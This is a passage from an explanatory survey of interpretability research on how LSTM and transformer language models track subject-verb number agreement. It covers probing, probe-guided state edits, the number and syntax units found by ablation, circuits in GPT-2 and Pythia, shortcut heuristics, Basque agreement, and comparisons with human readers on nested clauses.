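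The evidence for the stable code is stronger than the evidence for a separate code at the subject. Just after the subject, the state contains a lot of information about which noun the network has read. A probe trained there could learn a list of plural nouns, which would help much less a few words later. Hewitt and Liang's method of training probes on random labels, introduced a year later, could test for this. Probes trained mid-sentence could rely less on such a list, since the word just read varies from sentence to sentence and often has nothing to do with the subject.

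A probe trained on one component can also be tested on another. At step 4, the second layer's hidden state and cell state encoded number information similarly. This is expected from the LSTM's equations, because each hidden value is the matching cell value passed through tanh and then multiplied by a positive gate, so the two have the same sign.

### Errors that begin at the subject

In sentences where the model chose the wrong verb, probe accuracy fell below 50 per cent at steps 4 and 5, just after the attractor. A probe that finds no information about number should be right about half the time, so accuracy below that suggests that the states encoded the attractor's number instead of the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret the result differently, as showing that the states no longer contained any information about number.

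However, in sentences the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at steps 0 and 1, before the attractor arrived, than in sentences it got right. So the model had encoded the subject's number poorly from the start, which presumably made it easier for an attractor to overwrite. The study doesn't establish why the model encodes the number of some subjects poorly. Possible reasons are that the noun is rare or, like "series", has the same form in the singular and plural.

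### Nudging the state after the subject

If the record is poor at the subject, correcting it there should help the model choose the right verb. Giulianelli and colleagues trained four probes, for the hidden and cell states of both layers, and used them as follows:

1. The model reads the sentence up to and including the subject, then pauses.
2. Each probe takes its state h and computes p, the probability that the main verb is plural.
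3. The researchers compare p with the right answer y, which is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and calculate the gradient of the error, which gives the direction in which changing h would reduce the error fastest.
4. They move h a short way in that direction.
5. The model reads the rest of the sentence from the altered states, without further edits.

Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, a thesis that builds on this method, writes it as a general formula. For a linear probe with weights w and constant b, p = σ(w·h + b), and with the usual error measure for such a probe the new state is

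h′ = h + η(y − p)·w

where η sets the size of the step. Giulianelli and colleagues used 0.5.

For example, if a state with two coordinates is h = (0.1, 0.4) and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = 0, then w·h = −0.2 and p = 0.45, so the probe slightly favours a singular verb. If the right answer is plural, the edit adds 0.5 × 0.55 × (2, −1), which gives h′ = (0.65, 0.125). This raises w·h′ to about 1.17 and p to 0.76. If p had started at 0.98, the edit would have added only 0.01 × (2, −1). The method therefore makes large changes only when the probe's prediction is uncertain or wrong.

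Accuracy on Gulordava's original sentences rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, and on the nonce sentences from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent. There were only 41 original sentences and 369 nonce ones, so the net gains were 3 and 18 correct answers.

The edit also made probes on states after the subject more accurate, including probes on the gates, which the researchers had not edited. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). After the edit the values were −6.44 and −5.69, so the correct form was now more likely, mainly because the probability of the wrong one had fallen. The values for "in" and "2003" changed by less than 0.03. This sentence has no attractor, so the original error more likely came from a weak record of the subject.

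### An answer supplied from outside

The result is good evidence that the model uses the information the probes found. If the probes had relied on an accidental pattern that the rest of the network did not use, moving the state along that pattern would not have changed the verb. Hupkes's arithmetic study had no comparable test.

However, the researchers don't report useful controls such as an equally large move in a random direction or a push towards the wrong number. The latter should cause new errors if the direction controls the verb. The researchers chose the step size by trial and don't say which sentences they tried it on. Even with the right answer supplied at the subject, the model got about 90 of the nonce sentences wrong. The step may have been too small for these, or the model may have lost the number later in the sentence.

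Each edit uses the verb's correct number, which someone has to know in advance and which a language model doesn't have when it reads new text. So the accuracy gain also doesn't mean that the model became better at working out agreement. Giulianelli and colleagues found no strong change in perplexity on a small set of sentences, which they took to mean that the edit did little damage. When Ulmer repeated the experiment, the effect on perplexity was not statistically significant, so the edits did not noticeably improve word prediction in general either.

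Ulmer then tried editing an LSTM's states without number labels, during both training and testing, using signals available in any text. One signal was how unexpected the actual next word had been, which gave minor improvements at best and slowed the model considerably. The other was the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Making a model more certain doesn't help if the word it ranks highest is wrong, and these versions did worse than an ordinary LSTM.

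### Side effects of an edit

As with removing a property, moving the state along w may also change other properties that are correlated with number, such as how common a noun is. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a general difficulty with probe-guided edits, because a stronger edit may also do more damage to the rest of the representation.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the problem in BERT, using sentences from Linzen's agreement test. They edited the subject's number, then checked the result with separate probes trained on different sentences. Completeness is how fully these probes detect the new number. Selectivity is how little their reading of another property changes, here the number of a different noun just before the verb. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers combine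 them as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. Doing nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability of 0.

Every method Canby and colleagues tested gained on one measure at the expense of the other, and none was reliable in all of BERT's layers. Edits that replaced one number with the other were far more reliable than edits that tried to remove number altogether. This favours the approach of Giulianelli and colleagues, who pushed the state towards a particular value. They also edited the LSTM's state before it had read the attractor, which rules out the side effect that Canby and colleagues measured, but not changes to other properties of the subject. The size of the step matters too. For edits that follow a probe's gradient, the 2023 text of *Competence-Based Analysis of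 Language Models* recommends limiting it and checking the damage by experiment.

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used gradients from probes for sentence structure to edit the states of two versions of BERT. Their test sentences were ambiguous, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where "were" fits if the woman saw both and "was" fits if the dog begins a new clause. In the BERT trained to fill in missing words, editing the states towards one structure changed the model's predictions accordingly. The probes were also highly accurate in the version trained further to answer questions, but the researchers found no evidence that this model used the structure the probes detected.

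Researchers have since edited grammatical number in other transformers. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) compares editing BERT's states at the subject alone with editing them at every word. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million weights to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. For generated text, its method reflects the model's state across a boundary between singular and plural, but only if the total probability of "is", "are", "was" and "were" is high enough. This edit reverses whichever number the model has encoded, so it doesn't require the right answer.

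## The units that carry number across a phrase

Giulianelli and colleagues applied each probe to all 650 values in a layer, so the probes could not show which units held the subject's number. Other researchers examined single units, first in a network trained directly on agreement and then in a language model.

### Unit plots from a network trained on agreement

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues plotted the activity of all 50 units in their number-prediction network. They wrote pairs of sentence beginnings that differed in one word, such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The next verb should be plural after the first, because it belongs to "toys", but singular after the second, because it belongs to "boy", as in "the toys that the boy likes". They used different nouns in every combination of singular and plural, for a total of 80 beginnings. The network was right on all 40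 with "of" and on 37 of the 40 with "that".

Unit 1 followed this difference closely. It kept the first noun's number through the phrase with "of", but reset at "that" and then took on the second noun's number. A unit that copied the latest noun would have switched number in both cases.

The pattern weakened in a longer phrase, "The houses that the man from the office across the street". Here the verb should agree with "man", and the network wrongly predicted a plural. The plots show four kinds of behaviour:

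- Unit 1 gradually lost the effect of "that" as the phrase went on.
- Unit 0 kept a steady record of whether the text was inside a relative clause.
- Unit 46 kept the number of the main subject throughout.
- Unit 27 followed the number of the latest noun.

Unit 0 therefore still held a record of the clause when the network made its mistake. But Linzen and colleagues did not ablate any of these units, so the plots don't show which ones the prediction depended on. A language model isn't trained directly on agreement, so it might store number quite differently.

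### Zeroing 1,300 units one at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the English LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the agreement test each time.

Most of these tests used sentences built from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Only units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, had an exceptional effect. The table gives percentage accuracies, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

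| Words before the verb | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
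| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82 |

Zeroing unit 776 seriously reduced agreement accuracy only when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. With an attractor between subject and verb, zeroing the relevant unit lowered accuracy to roughly chance. Zeroing either unit had little effect when the subject was next to the verb or separated from it by only one or two simple adverbs.

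Accuracy depends more on the plural unit than on the singular unit. Without the plural unit, accuracy fell by about 21 points even on phrases like "the boys near the cars", where the nearest noun is also plural. On Linzen's Wikipedia sentences, zeroing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, while zeroing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Most of those sentences have no attractor, so they would rarely test what the singular unit does. This is a good reason to use sentences built from templates, although the templates cover only a few simple constructions.

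### One sentence through the plural unit

A unit that carries number across a phrase has to store it at the subject, keep it unchanged through the nouns that follow, and output it just before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates of both units and found nearly this pattern. The table traces "the boys near the car" through the plural unit. The values are invented and rounded, but they follow the published pattern.

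| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate value | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | – | – | – | 0 |
| boys | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.24 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.24 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.24 |

At "boys", the forget gate closes and clears whatever the unit held before. The input gate opens and the unit stores a negative value, which in this unit represents a plural subject. At "near", the forget gate opens, which preserves the value, but the input gate is still slightly open. The input gate is shut by the second "the", and the unit keeps its value. At "car", the candidate value is positive, but it has no effect on the cell state because the input gate is shut.

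The network has to predict the verb as soon as it has read "car", so the output gate opens at this step. The unit passes on tanh(−1.24), or about −0.85. Its output-layer weights are negative for plural verb forms and positive for singular ones. If these weights were −1 for "greet" and +1 for "greets", the unit would raise the score of "greet" by 0.85 and lower that of "greets" by the same amount. The ratio of the probability of "greet" to that of "greets" would then be more than five times what it would be with the unit at zero. Once the network has read "greet", the unit can overwrite the value because it has no further use.

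The singular unit works the same way for singular subjects, again with a negative value. The two units also inhibit each other. The weights from each unit to the other's input and forget gates are positive, so a negative value in one pushes the other's gates towards 0. This makes it less likely that both will hold grammatical number at the same time.

The only departure from the ideal pattern is the half-open input gate just after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that it helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. It may also explain why the singular unit's cell state falls below −1 before the verb. A cell that has just been cleared can't fall below −1 in one step, because the candidate value is always above −1 and the input gate is below 1.

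### Units that follow the latest noun

The network still handled the easiest sentences after losing either unit, so it must also store number somewhere else. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all the other units when the network read the subject, then applied it at later words, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had done. They used only sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject.

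The classifier still worked at the "the" before the second noun. At the second noun, its score fell to about zero (chance is 0.5), so the units had switched to the new noun's number. Classifiers that read only unit 776 or only unit 988 kept a high score throughout.

Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Like those of the two long-range units, their weights to singular and plural verbs have opposite signs. Zeroing all ten together hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten units did. The network therefore stores number in two sets of units, one that holds it across a phrase and one that updates with the latest noun. This fits the two codes that Giulianelli and colleagues had inferred from their probes, and helps explain why those probes could give the attractor's number.

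Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always held the right number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb form. The short-range units may have outweighed them in the output layer. The researchers made this observation informally and left the interaction between the two kinds of unit to later work.

### The unit that stays active until the verb

The plural unit has to store the number of "boys" in "the boys near the car" but not in "the car near the boys". The word is the same in both phrases, so the gates need some information about the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that might provide it.

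They measured structure by the number of open syntactic nodes, which is roughly the number of phrases that have begun but not yet finished. In their example, "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers", then falls to 2 at "are" because the long subject is complete.

Later words tend to have more open nodes, so a regression could predict the number of open nodes well just by estimating a word's position in the sentence. To prevent this, Lakretz and colleagues chose 4,033 words that evenly covered every combination of positions 7 to 12 and open-node counts 3 to 8. A linear regression on the hidden states of all the units predicted the count with an R² of 0.85. Lakretz and colleagues used the term "syntax units" for the units with unusually large weights in this regression.

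To test whether the network uses these units, the researchers zeroed them all together and compared the result with that of zeroing each of 1,000 random sets of the same size. Agreement across an intervening noun got significantly worse in most of the tests, but the result for plural subjects in the simplest of these templates was just short of significance (p = 0.052). The paper gives p-values for these comparisons but not the size of the drops.

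One syntax unit, number 1150, had a particularly clear pattern, with activity that rose from the subject to the main verb and then dropped abruptly. This also happened when a relative clause with its own verb came in between, and in sentences with two extra nouns and two extra verbs. The unit indicates that the main subject's verb is still to come, which is more useful for agreement than the count that the researchers used to find the unit. That count rises and falls within the phrase, and the unit's activity doesn't follow it.

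Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to both number units. The table gives the weights as z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a weight is from the average of all weights coming into the same gate.

| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit, 776 | Singular unit, 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

Unit 1150 is positive between the subject and the verb. This pushes the forget gates of the number units towards 1, which preserves their values, and their input gates towards 0, which prevents other nouns from changing those values. After the verb, unit 1150 turns negative and both effects reverse. Lakretz and colleagues call these signals a "remember flag" and an "update flag".

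Suppose unit 1150 outputs 0.8, its weights to the two gates are +6 and −6, and nothing else affects them. The forget gate is then σ(4.8) ≈ 0.99, and the input gate is σ(−4.8) ≈ 0.01. If unit 1150's output falls to −0.5, the forget gate becomes σ(−3) ≈ 0.05 and the input gate becomes σ(3) ≈ 0.95. The number unit then drops most of its old value and can store a new one.

A gate receives the other units' values from the previous step, so unit 1150 affects the number units one word later. At "near", their gates respond to its value at "boys", when its activity is still rising. This delay is another possible reason for the half-open input gate, besides compound nouns.

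The connections show how the network protects and clears the stored number, but the analysis did not cover the output gates, so it doesn't show what opens them just before the verb. Units other than 1150 probably also control the number units. When the researchers zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn, only zeroing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to chance on the hardest sentences. If unit 1150 alone had controlled the gates, zeroing it should have done similar damage.

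### What zeroing a unit can show

Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it rarely or never takes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that this can push a model far outside its usual range of activity. Some of the damage may come from this unusual state rather than from the missing information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) raises the same concern about networks that were not trained with some layers randomly switched off.

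Two common alternatives are mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation, which copies its value from another input. Both remove what varies between inputs and keep what stays constant. *The Hydra Effect* describes resampling as the most principled choice because it uses only values that the network has produced.

These methods don't always do less damage. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero was significantly less harmful than setting them to their average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used zeros in its main experiments on transformers and reached the same conclusions when it repeated them with averages.

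For the two English number units, zero is probably close to a normal value. The plural unit stores a value only when the subject is plural, so its cell state should be near zero after a singular subject. Zeroing the unit therefore removes the record of a plural subject. Setting it to its average instead could be worse. If the unit held −1.2 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, its average would be −0.6, which would look like a weak plural in every sentence.

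The errors are also unlikely to come from general disruption, because each unit mattered for only one number, singular or plural, and simple sentences were largely unaffected. This makes the case for the number units much stronger than the case for unit 1150, which rests mainly on its activity and weights.

Zeroing one unit at a time also misses units that can replace each other, as the short-range units seem able to do. The researchers held each unit at zero throughout the sentence, so the ablations don't show at which word the unit was needed.

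In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied agreement without relying on ablation. They found the point halfway between the word vectors for the subject's singular and plural forms, such as "boy" and "boys". They then moved the subject's vector gradually from this neutral point to the real word and measured how the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms changed. They used the chain rule from calculus to divide that change among all the routes from the subject to the verb through the network's gates and units.

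Most of the subject's influence ran along a single route through the same two units that Lakretz and colleagues had found. An attractor added an opposing contribution without weakening the subject's, and the network chose the wrong verb when the attractor's contribution was larger. This agrees with the earlier observation that the number units are usually right even when the network is wrong. The halfway vector isn't a real word, so this method also uses inputs that never appeared in training, though they lie between two that did.

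### Other seeds and another language

Lakretz and colleagues say in a footnote that their key findings also held when they trained the model from other random starts and with other settings, but they give no figures.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) give much more detail in a follow-up on Italian, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They examined Gulordava's Italian model and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each model's units by how much damage each one did when zeroed alone, then zeroed the top one, the top two, and so on.

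When the subject was plural and the attractor singular, zeroing fewer than four units reduced every model's accuracy to chance. Average accuracy across the 20 models reached chance after two units, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Zeroing more units took accuracy below chance, meaning the models tended to choose the singular verb.

In 19 of the 20 models, the researchers found the same gate pattern as in English. But seven of these models use one unit for both singular and plural, with opposite signs for the two. In Gulordava's Italian model, for example, unit 815 is negative after a singular subject and positive after a plural one. Zero is halfway between the two and probably a less natural value than for the English units.

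The Italian models also had units for grammatical gender. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy near the mother is handsome"), the adjective has to be masculine to agree with "bambino", even though "madre" is feminine. Zeroing three units reduced average accuracy on such sentences to 56 per cent with masculine subjects and 52 per cent with feminine ones.

Training therefore seems to produce a few long-range units fairly reliably, at least in LSTMs of this size and design. The evidence for the rest of the circuit is weaker. The researchers lacked the resources to look for syntax units in the Italian models, although they argue that similar units must control the number units there. They also used the small number of long-range units to predict which verbs in nested clauses would cause errors.

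### Agreement in transformers

A transformer can access earlier words directly, so it doesn't need a unit that stores the subject's number across a phrase such as "near the car". But it still has to represent the number, identify the subject and assign a higher probability to the correct verb form.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They adapted and extended the templates from the English LSTM study, but used a form of activation patching instead of setting neurons to zero. They copied one neuron's value from a sentence with the subject's number reversed into the model's run on the original sentence, and measured the change in

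y = P(wrong verb form) / P(right verb form)

For instance, if y rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the neuron's effect is 0.30/0.25 − 1 = 0.2. The value the neuron is set to comes from a real sentence, which avoids the main objection to zeroing.

In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, when the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects of the most influential neurons kept growing towards the top layer. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues compare these two patterns with the short-range and long-range mechanisms in the LSTM.

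The resemblance is loose. In the LSTM, some units keep the subject's number past another noun and others don't, whereas the transformer result concerns which layers matter most. XLNet, which is trained on many different word orders, had one pattern for all sentences. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) later found the two patterns across several languages and models, and found that models predicting words from left to right share agreement neurons between languages.

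Researchers have since looked for whole agreement circuits, like the small circuit that Gao and colleagues found for quotation marks. Africa (*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, 2025) searched for one among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. On prompts with one named subject, such as "Alice", a set of 12 heads reached 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for the full model. Prompts that combined plural subjects, negation and other changes needed 125 heads to reach 80 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the full model.

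This is weak evidence for a compact agreement circuit because the full model does poorly on the basic task, the prompts contain no attractors, and the search left out the layers between the attention heads. Africa also acknowledges that some of the chosen heads may attend to the first word whatever its grammatical role.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, provide a more detailed account. They studied saved copies of Pythia language models from throughout training, one model with about a billion weights and ten training runs of a model with 410 million. Their main test used sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is", and they ended with a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in the fully trained larger model. It works in three steps:

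1. Ten neurons respond strongly when the model reads a plural subject.
2. The attention head copies the number from the subject to the position just before the verb.
3. Eight neurons in later layers affect the choice of verb form. Some of them favour the right form, and others oppose it.

The researchers measured the circuit's importance by the model's preference for the right verb form, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the right form's probability to the wrong form's. This averaged 3.48 in the full model. Replacing the circuit's values with their averages reduced it to 0.76, a loss of 78 per cent. Replacing them with values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number changed it to −2.29, which is 83 per cent of the way to a complete reversal (−3.48).

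The head's output at each position has 256 dimensions, but a single direction accounts for almost all of its effect on agreement. The ten neurons at the subject respond about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that aren't nouns. Like the Italian LSTMs, this transformer seems to mark the plural and leave the singular as the default.

The circuit explains how number moves through the model, but not how the head picks out "key" rather than "cabinet". Picking out the right noun is the closest equivalent to what unit 1150 does, and it is still the less understood part in both kinds of network. Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and don't claim that it is complete. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number.

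The arrangement also changed during training, long after the model had learned the task. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the larger model already got both the singular and the plural version right in 99.0 per cent of sentence pairs, and two heads in layer 15 carried most of the number information. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end, and most came to depend on fewer neurons at the subject. Lakretz and colleagues examined only fully trained LSTMs, so it isn't known whether the units that carry number in an LSTM also change during training.

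The search method can also affect which circuit researchers find. Li and Subramani applied two standard methods to six other tasks in five transformers. When they searched for attention heads and whole layers of neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined components. Zeroing a different task's circuit often did about as much damage as zeroing the task's own. Circuits made up of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but the important neurons varied widely between examples.

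Yao and colleagues tested whether their circuit works beyond the sentences they used to find it. It had similar effects on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, and on 80 natural examples from Wikipedia. It failed on sentences with an added adverb, so the model must rely on something else for those. In the English LSTM, adding an adverb after the attractor had made agreement more accurate.

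## Does success on agreement show knowledge of sentence structure?

An LSTM language model could choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" in two ways. It might keep track of which noun is the subject, which requires some record of how the words group into phrases. Or it might use a shortcut, a rule about the order or frequency of words that ignores phrases but usually gives the right verb. Results on sentences with attractors show that a good LSTM does more than match the verb to the nearest noun, but a model can also pass that test with other shortcuts.

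Finding the subject's number inside the network doesn't show that the network knows sentence structure. If changing the subject's number changes the verb the network predicts, the network must use that number, but Lu and colleagues point out that it could do so through either a statistical shortcut or a general rule. For example, a network that always made the verb agree with the first noun would depend on the subject's number in every sentence whose first noun is the subject.

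### Shortcuts that survive attractors

Attractors come after the subject, so adding more of them doesn't make a first-noun rule more likely to fail. Such a rule would be wrong on at most about 20 per cent of the sentences with several attractors in Linzen's Wikipedia test. Kuncoro's best LSTM did better, with 13.8 per cent errors on sentences with four attractors, but the difference is too small to rule out heavy reliance on the first noun.

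Kuncoro's group examined this in a second 2018 paper, *The perils of natural behavioral tests for unnatural models*. According to Linzen and Baroni's summary, LSTM language models give too much weight to the number of the first noun, even when it is not the subject. A sentence such as "Near the lake the roads to the village are" can reveal this bias, because the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both singular but the subject, "roads", is plural.

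Linzen and Baroni describe LSTMs' tendency to treat relative clauses as short, another shortcut, which Linzen and Leonard found in 2018. English has no word that marks the end of these clauses. The shortcut may explain why Linzen's 2016 network wrongly predicted a plural verb after "The houses that the man from the office across the street". A network that treated the clause as finished would choose a verb that agrees with "houses" instead of "man".

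A model may also have a default number, which it chooses unless something in the sentence indicates the other. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, looked for defaults using contextual decomposition, which divides a network's output into the part due to chosen words, such as the subject, and the part due to everything else. They focused on sentences with phrases like "the boys near the car", in all four combinations of singular and plural nouns. Gulordava's English LSTM had a default number, and they report a similar effect in how it assigns gender to pronouns. The large Google model gave similar results.

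The 20 Italian LSTMs that Lakretz and colleagues studied all defaulted to the singular. With the most important units zeroed, they chose the singular verb about nine times out of ten after a plural subject and a singular noun.

Defaulting to the singular is not necessarily a flaw, since a network with only two numbers to distinguish needs to mark only one of them. But a model that always chose the singular, regardless of the subject, would still get every singular subject right, so success with plural subjects is better evidence that a model tracks the subject. Gulordava's intact Italian model scored 98 per cent with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and 94 per cent with a plural subject and a singular attractor, so it did far more than default to the singular.

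*Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well* (2020) reports that networks trained on harder sentences lost much less accuracy as attractors were added, but did worse on sentences unlike those in their training data. The paper concludes that the networks had learned subtler shortcuts that still did not capture the syntax.

### Rare constructions

In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen tested constructions that rarely occur in ordinary text. They built sentences from templates, which let them measure each construction separately. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) reuses the agreement templates and gives an example with a relative clause, "The customer that hates the dancer laughs".

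*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that an LSTM was almost perfect at agreement when the subject and verb were close together. It did much worse when other words came between them, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "The manager writes in a journal every day and likes to watch television shows". It also did poorly across object relative clauses, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims", where the farmer is the object of "love" and the subject of "swims".

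A general rule for agreement would apply to rare constructions as well as common ones. This failure is therefore better evidence for shortcuts than the rise in errors with each added attractor, since people also find sentences with more attractors harder. But the English LSTM with the number units did well on phrases like "the boy near the cars", so not all LSTMs have difficulty with prepositional phrases. Marvin and Linzen's test set also has fewer independent cases than sentences. *Attribution Analysis* notes that some sentences in the set are identical up to and including the verb, so a model that reads from left to right must make the same prediction for the verb in each.

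### Basque verbs and their several partners

A Basque verb can agree with up to three noun phrases. The ergative is the subject of a verb that takes an object, as in "she sees them". The absolutive is either that object or the subject of a verb without one, as in "she sleeps". The dative is roughly the indirect object. Noun endings mark role and number, but "-ak" can mark either a plural absolutive or a singular ergative. Word order is fairly free, so neither the first noun nor the one nearest the verb reliably has a particular role.

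Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained a bidirectional LSTM directly on this task, using about 936,000 sentences from the Basque Wikipedia. The network received a whole sentence with one verb hidden and predicted whether each of the verb's three partners was singular, plural or absent. The table gives percentage accuracies for networks trained and tested on different versions of the text.

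| Text | Ergative | Absolutive | Dative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 87.1 | 93.8 | 98.0 |
| Case endings only, without the words | 69.0 | 83.7 | 97.0 |
| Words without their case endings | 83.8 | 87.8 | 97.3 |
| Sentences with one verb and no "-ak" | 92.6 | 97.2 | 99.1 |

Linzen's network, trained directly on English agreement, was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Only about 3.5 per cent of the Basque sentences contain a dative, so always answering "absent" would be right about 96.5 per cent of the time. The Basque network had a similarly high accuracy on datives but found only 54.9 per cent of them.

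The low ergative score is partly due to the task itself. Because the verb already shows the subject's number, Basque writers often leave the subject out. In 55 per cent of the sentences whose verb marks a third-person plural ergative, no word has the matching ending, "-ek". In these sentences, the network often has to guess.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reversed the task. They left the verbs in place, removed the case endings from the nouns, and trained the network to restore them. F1 scores ranged from 65.0 for the plural dative to 85.5 for the singular absolutive.

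They then tested whether the network used a shortcut, linking each noun to the closest verb. In sentences containing "da" ("is") and one other verb, the F1 score for "-ak" was 84.1 when the closest verb was the right one and 76.9 when it wasn't. For "-ek" the difference was only about two points. A linear probe, trained to detect whether a word belonged with its closest verb, was right for 70.2 per cent of the words whose ending the network had restored correctly and 56.2 per cent of the others. Always giving the more common answer would be right 62.4 per cent of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues call this tentative evidence that the network relied on nearby words instead of sentence structure.

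### One store for two subjects

Lakretz and colleagues used the number units to predict a specific failure. They reasoned that once the Italian LSTM's few long-range units hold the main subject's number, the network cannot reliably store a second one. The short-range units can hold another number, but only until the next noun.

In "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters", an English version of their Italian sentences, "watches" should agree with "farmer", and "know" with "boys". The table shows what the two kinds of unit should hold if they work as described.

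| Word just read | Long-range units | Short-range units | Correct next verb | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | plural | plural | – | – |
| farmer | plural | singular | – | – |
| fathers | plural | plural | watches | watch (wrong) |
| watches | plural | singular | know | know (right) |

After "fathers", both the short-range and the long-range units indicate a plural, so the network should choose the wrong inner verb more often than chance. It should do better on the outer verb, although that verb is farther from its subject. In the shorter sentence, without "near the fathers", the short-range units would still hold the singular number of "farmer" at the inner verb, but the long-range units would hold a plural, so Lakretz and colleagues made no firm prediction.

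As a control, they used sentences such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", in which the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. They tested the network on 4,096 sentences of each type. In the control sentences, the main number unit returned to about zero after "says" and then stored the number of "friend". In the nested sentences, it held the main subject's number until the outer verb.

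They also tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students on the same constructions. Each student read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, a third were correct, and the rest were fillers, some with other kinds of mistakes. The researchers counted an error when a student missed a verb with the wrong number. The table shows the results for sentences whose two subjects differ in number.

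| Sentence and verb | LSTM | Italian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Control, second verb | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Nested, outer verb | Better than chance | Fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Short nested, inner verb | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than on the outer verb |
| Long nested, inner verb | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance (p = 0.028) |

The prediction based on the number units was therefore right for the LSTM. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but adding a phrase such as "near the fathers" did not make the inner verb significantly harder for them.

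The comparison between the LSTM and people is not exact. The LSTM chose between two verb forms, so chance is 50 per cent. That baseline is less natural for people, because students who tended to accept sentences would miss many mistakes even if no other noun misled them. The main analysis also used only conditions with a plural attractor, where people are known to make the most errors.

These results show that the LSTM is sensitive to sentence structure, but for only one long dependency at a time. A fully recursive rule would apply again inside the clause and get the inner verb right. The simplest shortcuts don't fit the results either. A first-noun rule would get the outer verb right and the inner verb wrong, as the LSTM does, but it would fail on the control sentences whenever "son" and "friend" differed in number, and the LSTM made almost no errors there. The LSTM can therefore store a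 new subject's number once the previous subject's verb has appeared.

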